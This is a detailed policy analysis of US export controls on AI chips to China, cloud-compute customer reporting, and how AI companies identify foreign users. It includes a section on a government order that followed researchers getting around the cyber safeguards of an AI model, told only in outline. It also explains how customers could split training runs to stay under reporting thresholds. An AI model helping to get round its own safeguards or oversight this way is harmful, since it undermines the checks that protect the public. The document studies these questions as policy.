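The most damaging names belonged to companies that weren't the main buyers. Nvidia's applications listed Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix Information Technologies as possible installers of the systems in data centres. New York Times reporters had already visited both companies' offices and found them empty, and the people they met there had never heard of either one. According to RedState's summary, the newspaper also found that two of New Matrix's owners had links to a company that Commerce blacklisted in 2024, and that Maginfra shared staff and patents with Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese server maker.

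An installer matters because it handles the chips before the buyer does and could send some of them elsewhere. Empty offices don't prove that this happened. Mast called both companies "fake", but the committee's description of them as "possible" smuggling fronts is more defensible. Neither company answered CNBC's questions, according to Inquisitr.

It is also unclear what BIS approved. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes the two companies as approved buyers. Dhar writes that the committee highlighted approved sales to them, but also that many applications listed them as installers. Mast spoke only of what it would mean "if" BIS had approved sales to them. Settling this would require matching each application that names them with BIS's decision and the role the company was to play.

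The annual report to Congress might have missed all of this, because Public Law 119-34 doesn't require BIS to name installers.

In another application, dated 6 April, Nvidia sought to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, a company in Hong Kong. Dhar reports that Lettall's past ownership traces partly to an investment firm controlled by the sister of an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. The Justice and Commerce Departments said in November that Megaspeed was under criminal investigation for possible chip smuggling. According to RedState, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list in June 2025, after Commerce investigators asked for its sales records. Nvidia says it never shipped an H200 to Lettall and won't do so.

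Nvidia's application for Lettall also put the risk of diversion at "low". The rating never varied, so it couldn't help a licensing officer tell riskier applications from safer ones. In May 2025 BIS had published a list of warning signs for sellers of advanced chips to watch for, including empty offices, little presence online, and large orders from new customers. At least two of the installers appear to match the list. Nvidia may have had evidence about these companies that reporters lacked, or it may have thought the licence conditions would keep the risk low. An applicant wants the sale, so its own rating deserves little weight, and the records don't show how much weight BIS gave it.

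### Approved and shipped

After BIS approved a sale of H200s, the buyer still had to go through with the order and satisfy the Chinese government. The chips, which Nvidia's suppliers assemble in Taiwan, then had to pass through the United States for a security check and a 25 per cent tariff. A sale could fail at any of these steps, so BIS's tables list the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped".

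Officials and Nvidia later filled in some of what happened:

| Date in 2026 | Evidence about shipments |
|---|---|
| 24 February | A Commerce official tells the House committee that Nvidia has sold no H200s to China |
| 11 May | BIS lists 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips as approved but none as shipped |
| July | Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, says that H200 exports have begun but are "minimal" |
| August to October | Nvidia books $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China |
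| November | Nvidia says that it has stopped shipping the chips |

David Peters, who runs export enforcement at the Commerce Department, made the February statement, which Bloomberg Government reported in *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld reported the July statement.

The $2.4 billion in Nvidia revenue would pay for 80,000 H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each, about one in seven of the Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by May. The actual number sold could be much higher or lower, because Nvidia also made some sales in the previous quarter and the revenue may include other equipment. The estimate is consistent with Nvidia's statement to investors, as RedState reports it, that it shipped a fraction of what it was allowed to.

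So 879,868 is a poor estimate of how many chips China received, but a much better measure of how many the US government was willing to let it have, which is more relevant for judging BIS's decisions. Beijing's reluctance appears to explain much of the gap between the two. If Chinese officials had been keener, the same licences could have led to several times as many deliveries, and BIS would have had no further say unless it changed or withdrew the licences.

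The government could probably publish a shipment count without asking companies for anything new. BIS's tables already list a status for each sale, and every licensed H200 was supposed to pass through US customs. Kessler must have had some figure in mind when he told Congress that shipments were minimal. An updated table would answer the question reporters asked most often in November.

The tables have other gaps. They stop on 11 May, when 23 applications were still pending, and BIS approved more sales afterwards. By July it had cleared a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. Business Today notes that the committee's document also didn't specify which chip models the approved companies had applied for. The records don't show whether approved chips were later shipped under amended licences or through other countries, according to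 EconoTimes.

### How companies, officials and lawmakers responded

Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo defended the process, saying that the review took more than half a year and that approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". The company called its shipments limited, legal and authorised. AMD said it complies with export law and has rigorous procedures. These statements do not explain why every application rated the risk as low, or how Nvidia checked the installers.

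In 2021, Commerce complained about an arbitrary snapshot. This time, a BIS spokesperson said that the records proved the department's "long track record of transparency with Congress", since it had told lawmakers about rejections as well as approvals. This is a fair defence against the charge of hiding the sales from Congress, but it doesn't justify keeping them from the public, who learned the details only because the committee overrode the usual secrecy. The spokesperson added that several agencies take part in licensing decisions and that the January rule had placed significant new security requirements on applicants.

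The two parties largely agreed. Mast concentrated on the suspected fronts, while Meeks said that BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny" and that the public deserved to know how the government makes these decisions. Republican chairmen rarely publish records that embarrass a Republican administration, so the release is harder to dismiss as partisan. The timing was still political. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned in a scandal connected with Megaspeed, and President Trump was meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the same day.

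Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, didn't think the numbers were high. He told CNBC that BIS had approved about one chip in four and wasn't approving everything "willy nilly". The returned applications for South-East Asia support his view. But McGuire's complaint was about whether BIS examined the sales it did approve, and a low overall share is weak evidence of that.

On the day of the release, Nvidia's shares fell 3.3 per cent and AMD's fell 7.7 per cent, while the Nasdaq index fell 2.2 per cent. AMD's drop lends some support to companies that say disclosure can hurt them, but one day's prices are weak evidence, especially in a week with a lot of other news about chips.

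On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of the older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions because the proper limits were in place and the new rule had dealt with remote access. Lawmakers were less satisfied, and the House committee planned December hearings with Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott said that Lutnick and Huang had agreed to testify. EconoTimes reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had also subpoenaed Nvidia to find out whether its advanced chips had reached China and whether anyone had misled its investors.

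## Reporting foreign customers who train models on rented computing power

The licence records that a House committee published in November 2026 list companies that wanted to buy chips. A company that rents chips may appear only in the accounts of the data centre it rents from, so the government would have to get its name from the operator. The Commerce Department designed a reporting system for this in January 2024 but seems never to have put it into force. In November 2026 it instead began to require licences for large rentals abroad.

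### The January 2024 proposal

The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed rules for "infrastructure as a service", cloud services in which a customer rents processing power, storage or networks and decides what software to run. The rules would apply to American providers, such as Amazon and Microsoft. A Malaysian operator with its own servers would have no duties, even if all its chips came from Nvidia, unless it resold an American company's service.

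Before opening an account, a provider must establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it. If they all are US persons, the provider need do nothing more. Otherwise it must collect the foreign customer's or owner's name, address, contact details and means of payment, the places from which they will use the service, and the internet addresses they log in from. It must then verify their identity, using documents or some other method, and keep the records for at least two years after the account is closed or last used. These requirements apply to every foreign account, including free trials and servers that host a blog.

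The definitions leave some gaps. Five foreign investors who each own 20 per cent of a company all fall below the ownership test, although any of them who controls the company still counts. The proposal also treats anyone located in the United States as a US person, including a Chinese engineer who rents chips while in San Francisco, even if export law treats the engineer as foreign.

American cloud companies also sell through foreign resellers, whose customers they may never deal with directly. The proposal requires the American provider to ensure that each reseller runs its own identification programme. If Commerce asks for a reseller's written programme, the provider has ten days to supply it. If the provider knows that a reseller hasn't fixed its failings, it must end the relationship within 30 days.

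Each year the provider must certify to Commerce that its programme and those of its resellers meet the standard. The form includes the number of customers, a list of foreign resellers and details of any foreign accounts that the provider couldn't verify. The form doesn't list foreign customers, but investigators can request their names from the provider.

Commerce receives a foreign customer's name automatically only when that customer trains a large model. A provider must report when it has "knowledge" of a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The proposal borrows its definition of knowledge from export law. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that this definition includes awareness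 that something is highly probable. A provider therefore can't avoid the duty by ignoring an obvious sign.

Commerce gave examples of what would count. In one, an American company invests in a foreign company, pays partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model. In another, a model that looked too weak to report turns out during training to be more capable, and the duty to report begins when the provider has reason to believe this.

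The report must include at least:

- the foreign customer's name, address, contact details and means of payment
- its beneficial owners, including the ultimate one
- the internet addresses it logs in from, with dates and times
- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- the expected start and end dates
- the model of chip
- the security measures for the trained weights, and any serious security incident in the previous four years

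This is nearly a full record of a training run, but it omits the customer's own client. If a Singapore contractor trains a model for a Chinese company, the provider must report the transaction because it is on that company's behalf, but the report's minimum contents cover only the contractor and its owners.

The provider must file within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller has the same 15 days to report to the provider, which must pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. These deadlines can conflict, because a reseller that learns what its customer is doing 40 days after the transaction can still report on time, when the provider's deadline has already passed.

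The reporting period can start when the parties sign, so Commerce might hear about a 100-day training run before it begins. Failing to report could cost a provider $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The proposal does not require Commerce to share the training reports with Congress or the public. Commerce must notify two congressional committees only when it bans or restricts accounts for a particular country or person, and these are not the committees that receive the export licence reports.

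### The two executive orders behind it

The proposal combined instructions from two presidents. Trump's Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, required Commerce to make cloud providers verify and record the identity of foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers from renting American servers. Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, added the requirement to report AI training.

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 but left his own earlier order in place. The Department of Commerce therefore lost its instruction to collect training reports but could still have finished the rules on identifying customers. It doesn't appear to have done so. The rules were still a proposal in March 2025, and a bill that a member of Congress drafted in January 2026 would order the department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, which suggests that it wasn't already doing so.

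### Which training runs would have counted?

The proposal left the technical conditions, including the minimum model size, to later rules. Until Commerce wrote those rules, Order 14110 set two default conditions. Training had to take more than 10²⁶ operations in total, meaning individual calculations such as additions or multiplications. It also had to take place on a cluster in a single data centre with a fast internal network and a theoretical peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second.

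Suppose a foreign company plans to train a model for 100 days on rented chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100, and the company gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actual speed of one chip | 0.4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second |
| Work by one chip in 100 days | 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8,640,000 seconds | about 3.46 × 10²¹ operations |
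| Chips needed for 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ ÷ (3.46 × 10²¹) | about 29,000 |
| Theoretical peak of the cluster | 29,000 × 10¹⁵ | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second |

The run reaches the first threshold, but the cluster's speed is only 29 per cent of the second. The default required both, so the provider wouldn't have had to report the customer. To reach the second threshold, the company would need 100,000 chips, which would finish the run in about 29 days. A company could therefore avoid a report by training more slowly. With 99,000 chips, it could do 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, more than three times the first threshold, and still stay under the second.

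Under the same order, developers in the United States had to report if either their model or their cluster was large enough. Commerce could have applied the same test to foreign customers, and the run in the example would then have counted.

But the customer could divide the work between two providers, each supplying 14,500 chips and performing 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the first threshold. This might not matter legally, because the test applies to the whole model, and a provider that knew about the other half would have to report. However, each provider may see only its own contract. Neither would then report, so Commerce couldn't add the halves together either.

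Bank customers have evaded reporting thresholds for decades. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how customers avoided a requirement to report transactions over $10,000 in a day by splitting them across several accounts or days. Congress later made this a crime. Splitting a training run is harder than splitting a bank deposit because developers want their chips in one large cluster with fast connections, but a company with a strong reason to hide might still accept a slower run.

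A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Egan and Heim cite estimates that the computing power used in training was doubling every six to twelve months, so a threshold that covers a handful of developers one year will cover many more a few years later. Better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability, so a model that would once have worried the government can fall below the threshold. They propose that government and industry review the threshold regularly.

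Even a well-chosen threshold is hard to apply to a customer's bill. Developers run experiments and make failed attempts before the final training run, so their total computing use can be two to four times what the final run needs. A customer billed for 10²⁶ operations might have used as few as 2.5 × 10²⁵ of them in the final run.

### Egan and Heim's alternative

Egan and Heim's scheme predates Commerce's proposal and would require more information about fewer customers. It would apply only to customers whose total use of computing power reaches a threshold, which Egan and Heim suggest setting at first near the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. Providers would identify these customers' directors, senior managers and board members as well as their owners, ask what the computing power is for, and find out whether they are renting it to someone else. American developers would go through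 the same checks.

The provider would report only those large customers that match a "high-risk" profile set by the government, which might include a place on the Entity List, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need. Commerce would learn of fewer customers than under its own proposal, which would require a report for every foreign training run above the threshold. It would also depend more on the provider's judgement about who looks risky.

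The scheme handles a divided training run better. Egan and Heim want providers to set warnings below the threshold, for instance at 50 and 80 per cent of it. In the example, each of the two providers would reach the 50 per cent warning. With three providers, each would reach only 33 per cent and none would get a warning.

They also want providers to compare customers. This may conflict with US antitrust law, which limits what competitors can tell each other, although the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise concerns. A technique called private set intersection lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. It would find a customer that used the same name with both providers, but to find one that used two shell companies, the providers would also have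 to compare beneficial owners.

A provider could also require the customer to state in writing the total operations planned for the model and the names of any other providers. Only the customer is sure to know the full plan. Some customers would lie, but a false statement would give the provider grounds to close the account and give investigators something to check.

### What the 2026 measures would make someone report

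The January 2026 rule requires Chinese buyers of H200 chips to screen their customers, which could matter if, for example, a Chinese cloud company rents its chips to a military laboratory. But the rule covers chips that Commerce has licensed for China, so it doesn't help with a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the U.S. House passed 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote access to American technology, much as it controls exports. The act would not itself require anyone to report customers. Commerce would have to tell two congressional committees about any regulations it planned, but it would learn renters' names only if it wrote rules requiring that information.

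The Senate version, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), covers only cloud infrastructure and users connected with China or a few other countries, while the House bill covers any foreign person and any network connection. The Senate bill would add remote access to the general annual report that BIS already publishes and require one public report on how the law was working. Neither report would have to name a customer. Both bills would also extend the confidentiality of licence files to applications for remote access.

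A draft bill by Representative Josh Gottheimer, U.S. Congress (2026), comes closer to the 2024 proposal. It would require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. They would also have to notify the intelligence agencies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency when an entity associated with a "specified foreign entity", a term from the tax code, used their service. Although its title refers to training AI models, the bill sets no training threshold for this duty and doesn't require the notice to describe a training run.

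Congress would get an annual report for five years with the percentage of cloud customers that are specified foreign entities. That percentage could be misleading. If ten customers out of a million were Chinese companies training frontier models, they would make up 0.001 per cent of customers. Congress would learn much more from the share of computing power they used.

Commerce then acted without waiting for Congress. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The firm also notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. If a court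 agrees that BIS needed that authority, the government could lose the records as well as the restrictions.

The rule produces records mainly through licence applications. An operator abroad that already supplied more than the permitted computing power to companies from China or another restricted country has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, but Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) notes that a company must make a submission to BIS to use the exemption.

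Much of the other information stays with companies. Katten says that if a data centre won't answer a supplier's questions about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. Some data centres may be unable to answer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to the information they need about their customers' customers.

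BIS may have discouraged some operators from applying. According to the National Law Review, BIS maintains that its October 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier arrangements contestable. To apply now, an operator has to describe a service that BIS may consider illegal. Without some assurance about penalties, the operator might prefer to end the contract quietly, and BIS would never learn who the customer was.

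The November rule would cover the training run in the example if the customer were Chinese. Its threshold equals about 750 H100s, so 29,000 chips are about 39 times the threshold, and each half of a divided run is about 19 times. The rule also adds together "linked" data centres that share resources and workloads, though it is unclear whether this covers two rival providers whose only connection is a customer's software. An operator can check the threshold when it signs the contract because the threshold measures speed rather than total operations, which add up only as the customer uses the chips.

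But the rule wouldn't require a licence for the same rental to a French or Indian company training a model for itself. It also doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because nobody exports the chips. The 2024 proposal covered both cases.

| Measure | Who must act | What the government receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | A named report on each large foreign training run | Apparently never finalised |
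| H200 rule, January 2026 | Chinese buyers, who must screen their customers | Information in the licence file | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | Nobody until Commerce writes rules | Nothing automatically | Passed the House |
| Gottheimer bill, January 2026 | US cloud providers | Verified identities of certain foreign users | Draft |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Chip suppliers and data centres abroad | Licence applications for large rentals to restricted companies | In force |

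### Cost, privacy and lost customers

Customer checks can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. They expect their own scheme to cost far less because it would affect only a few customers, who spend tens of millions of dollars and usually negotiate with a sales team anyway. These customers have also already given their banks most of the same information.

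That argument is a good defence of a scheme for large customers, but not of the 2024 proposal, which covers every foreign account. Commerce would exempt providers with an approved anti-abuse programme from the identification rules, though they would still have to file training reports. Dropping the checks on small accounts would save more, but customers could then avoid detection more easily by using many of them.

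A cloud reporting rule would also cost the government money, because it would probably have to investigate companies and fine those that don't comply. From 1972 to 1985, regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000.

Egan and Heim respond to privacy concerns by pointing out that a provider needn't look at a customer's code or data, because it already counts chip-hours for billing and can convert them into operations. But a provider can't tell from chip-hours what the customer did. Running a finished model for millions of users can take as much computing power as training a new one, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing the customer's work at all. The type of cluster and how its chips are connected offer some clues, but a provider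 that respects its customers' privacy will sometimes have to guess.

The 2024 proposal raises a different privacy problem, because it would have providers store payment details and login records for ordinary foreign customers. Providers would have to protect these records, for example with encryption, and limit who could see them. Collecting less data would be safer, because a breach would expose fewer records.

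The risk of losing customers is harder to dismiss. Egan and Heim accept that if the United States acts alone, customers who value privacy may move to providers in countries with looser rules. The government could then no longer monitor those customers or have a provider cut them off. Being able to cut off access is the main advantage of renting chips to a foreign company over selling them. Egan and Heim want other countries to adopt similar schemes, and suggest that the United States could use its control over chip exports to persuade them.

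The November rule already uses that control. Because it applies to the chips, a customer can't avoid it by moving from an American provider to a Malaysian one with the same hardware. The customer could still move to a provider that uses Chinese chips, which Beijing is promoting.

A duty to report would probably drive away fewer customers than a licence requirement, because customers could keep working while officials read the report. Under the November rule, an operator may have to wait for a decision, and Dechert warns that licensing limits can reduce a data centre's revenue and the value of the collateral for its loans.

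## Identifying foreign users and foreign staff

A customer who rents thousands of chips normally negotiates a contract, so the data centre's operator at least knows who the customer is. AI companies also sell access to millions of people they never meet. Some users give an email address and a card number. Others log in through an employer's account, or use an app without knowing whose model it runs on. To report how many of these users are foreign, a company must choose a definition of "foreign" and then find evidence of which users meet it.

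### What a company can know about a user

Every request comes from an internet address, which can usually be matched to a country. This evidence is easy to collect and covers every user, including those with free accounts. But it shows only where the connection appears to be, and a virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Beijing appear to be in Los Angeles. The Free Press Journal, summarising a Financial Times investigation from July 2026, says that TikTok's owner ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions to Anthropic's Claude models, which they used through VPNs.

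Anthropic has responded by checking signals such as the time zone on a user's computer. A Los Angeles address with a clock on Beijing time is suspicious. The check is less helpful for a Singapore address, because Singapore keeps the same time as Beijing, and a careful user can change the clock setting.

Payment details are harder to fake than an internet address because a bank has usually checked the cardholder's identity. But they identify only the person who made the initial payment, so an engineer who expenses a subscription to ByteDance looks like any other private subscriber. A card's country of issue also isn't evidence of its holder's citizenship.

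A company could ask users for their nationality, but anyone with a reason to lie would. Checking passports is more reliable. According to PPC Land, Anthropic published a privacy policy on 8 June 2026 that allowed biometric identity checks, on consumer accounts only, from 8 July. Even a genuine passport may not show whether a user counts as foreign. A Chinese citizen with US permanent residence isn't a foreign person under export law, but a Chinese passport alone doesn't show that. A dual national can choose which passport to present.

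An AI company knows which organisation signed a business contract, but the customer usually decides who gets a login, so even an accurate account name is a poor guide to where the users work. The Financial Times found that the Chinese payments group Ant had given employees corporate Claude accounts. Employees reached the accounts through Ant's intranet, which was connected to its Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*.

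Identifying the ultimate parent takes more research, and the result depends on a threshold. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations that are more than 50 per cent owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered in places Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a firm in Singapore. The Beijing company controls both firms, but its share of the Singapore firm is 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6). Anthropic's policy would probably still bar the Singapore firm, because it also refers to control. A report that multiplied the shares and applied a 50 per cent threshold would not count the firm as Chinese.

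AI companies know least about the customers of their resellers. A developer may see only the cloud company or app maker that sends the requests. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that customers build models into internal tools and autonomous agents, so an employee can use a model without logging in to it. Some resellers hide their customers on purpose. Anthropic has been trying to shut down "transfer stations", which relay requests from users in China through accounts overseas.

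### One account, seven counts

Suppose a data-analysis firm in Singapore buys one business account with 100 logins. A company in Hangzhou owns 80 per cent of the firm. The firm employs 40 Singaporeans, 30 Chinese citizens, 20 Indians and 10 Americans. Twenty of them work in San Francisco, including five Chinese citizens who are US permanent residents. Nobody else has a second citizenship or any special status in US law.

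| What the AI company counts | Foreign | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts, by billing country | 1 | 0 |
| Accounts, by ultimate parent | 1 | 1 |
| People, by location | 80 | 0 |
| People, by employer's country | 100 | 0 |
| People, by employer's ultimate parent | 100 | 100 |
| People, by citizenship | 90 | 30 |
| Individuals who are foreign persons in US export law | 85 | 25 |

The same account therefore gives anywhere from 1 to 100 foreign users, and from 0 to 100 Chinese ones. All seven counts are correct, but they answer different questions. Someone who worries that Beijing could put pressure on the firm's owners needs the count by ultimate parent. A lawyer who wants to know which individuals might need an export licence needs the last row. (The firm itself is also a foreign person.)

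The AI company could fill in the first five rows from its contract, its logs and some research into ownership. It would need the customer's personnel files for the last two. If the customer put the model into a shopping app with 50,000 users, none of those users would appear in the table.

### Chinese-owned companies in Singapore

OpenAI and Google have real customers much like this one. In July 2026 they confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three parent companies that were all on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list. The OECD's *OpenAI and Google Supply AI Models to Blacklisted Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that the sales were legal.

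OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China. If it reported users by country alone, its figure for China could be close to zero, while three of China's largest technology groups would appear under Singapore, along with local banks and students. As with chip shipments, its report would also need to give the country of each customer's ultimate parent company.

The subsidiary's country and its parent's country would have to appear in one entry, as "Singapore, with a parent in China", so that nobody counted the customer twice. The parent's country also doesn't show who used the model. OpenAI and Google confirmed that the subsidiaries were customers, but that doesn't establish whether engineers in Hangzhou or Shenzhen used the accounts too.

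The companies disagree about whether to serve such customers. OpenAI told the Financial Times, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access", according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. It serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. In June it suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and told the US government. Google also forbids distillation, but Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* reports that it admitted sophisticated users can get around geographical limits.

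Anthropic bans Chinese-owned companies from using its models in any country. Chris McGuire, who criticised the chip approvals, would go further by having the government block Chinese companies from using the most advanced models, wherever they log in. His view makes sense if the main danger is that a parent company will use the model to catch up with American developers, because the parent benefits in the same way wherever its subsidiary signs the contract.

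But a ban probably makes the records less accurate. A Chinese subsidiary has little reason to hide its name if it can lawfully buy access, but once Anthropic bans it, it can get access only by disguising itself. Anthropic told Congress that it believed Alibaba had created about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. Alibaba hasn't commented on the allegation. If the allegation is true, a count of accounts would have counted one company as about 25,000 apparently unrelated users, and a report of Anthropic's known Chinese corporate customers might still have listed none.

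### The June 2026 order

In June 2026, the US government tested how well an AI company could identify foreign users, probably without intending to. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

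On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026), the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Fortune (2026), said that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality.

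Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". This claim covers only real-time verification. With a few months' notice, Anthropic could have asked consumers for passports and required business customers to vouch for their staff. It would still have depended on those customers to tell the truth and on resellers to do the same checks.

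Applying for licences wasn't a realistic alternative either. The letter called for an "individually-validated license", and Anthropic says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, thousands of times the number of applications that BIS handles in a year.

#### Commerce's case and Anthropic's

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It was concerned that this would give the public version capabilities like those of Mythos, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). The administration also said that Anthropic hadn't responded seriously to Amazon's warning, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the decision "was based on our evaluation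 of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same weaknesses. In one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a weakness, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

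These tests are good evidence that the examples in the report weren't especially dangerous. They are weaker evidence that nobody could have taken the technique further, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. The company also says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see how CAISI's work supported the order. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and Kessler didn't describe what CAISI had found.

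Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Kessler said the agency didn't need the usual review by other departments because it had sent a letter to one company rather than deciding a licence application. Congress seems to have had little information at first. When Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June, it relied on "publicly available accounts and discussions with relevant experts" to describe the department's actions.

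An order based on nationality was also an odd response to a flaw in the safeguards, because an American criminal could use the same technique as a foreign one. The government probably chose export law because it allowed action within hours, but it applies only to foreigners. The order worked as a general recall only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones.

#### How access came back

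On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Commerce was in effect screening users by employer instead of nationality. A user's employer is much easier to check, and screening this way gives the government a list of organisations it can keep.

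Fable remained under the original order, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff were allowed to use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one designed for the public.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government early access to major new models and faster warnings about misuse. Its published commitments didn't include checking users' nationality, so the episode ended without a count of Fable's foreign users or a better way to count them.

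The suspension caused problems abroad. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June over the loss of access. In Singapore, a member of parliament asked how the country would protect itself against further American restrictions. The digital development ministry replied that frontier models were helpful for specific uses such as advanced research (MDDI, 2026).

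### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department assumed in its order that answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this, especially for foreigners inside the United States. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, but a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. BIS itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone isn't a release.

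Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which computers run. With enough effort, an expert can work backwards from object code to source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of slow extraction doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a model one.

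The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that an individual answer could be controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. This fits the earlier finding that leading models gave out information that would probably count as controlled military data. But the letter restricted the models as a whole without mentioning particular answers. It also cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, although the letter itself applied to foreigners from all countries.

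Reporting depends heavily on the disputed question of what counts as an export. If access is an export, an AI company needs to know who its foreign users are to obey the law, much as a chip supplier does. If only certain answers are exports, it needs to know who received those answers. If neither counts, export law gives the company no reason to collect its users' nationality, and Congress would have to create one.

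### Foreign staff

An AI company knows far more about its employees than about its users. Anthropic, for example, tells job applicants in a notice that it may collect their nationality, citizenship, country of birth, visa information and copies of their passports. An employer can therefore usually work out who is a foreign person, but has difficulty deciding which kinds of access count as a release.

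Suppose a lab in California employs a researcher who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. Giving her access to a file containing controlled technology counts as a "deemed export" to China, so the lab needs a licence before she opens it if it would need one to send the file there. If she had become a permanent resident of Canada after acquiring her Chinese citizenship, the deemed export would be to Canada, because the rule uses a person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

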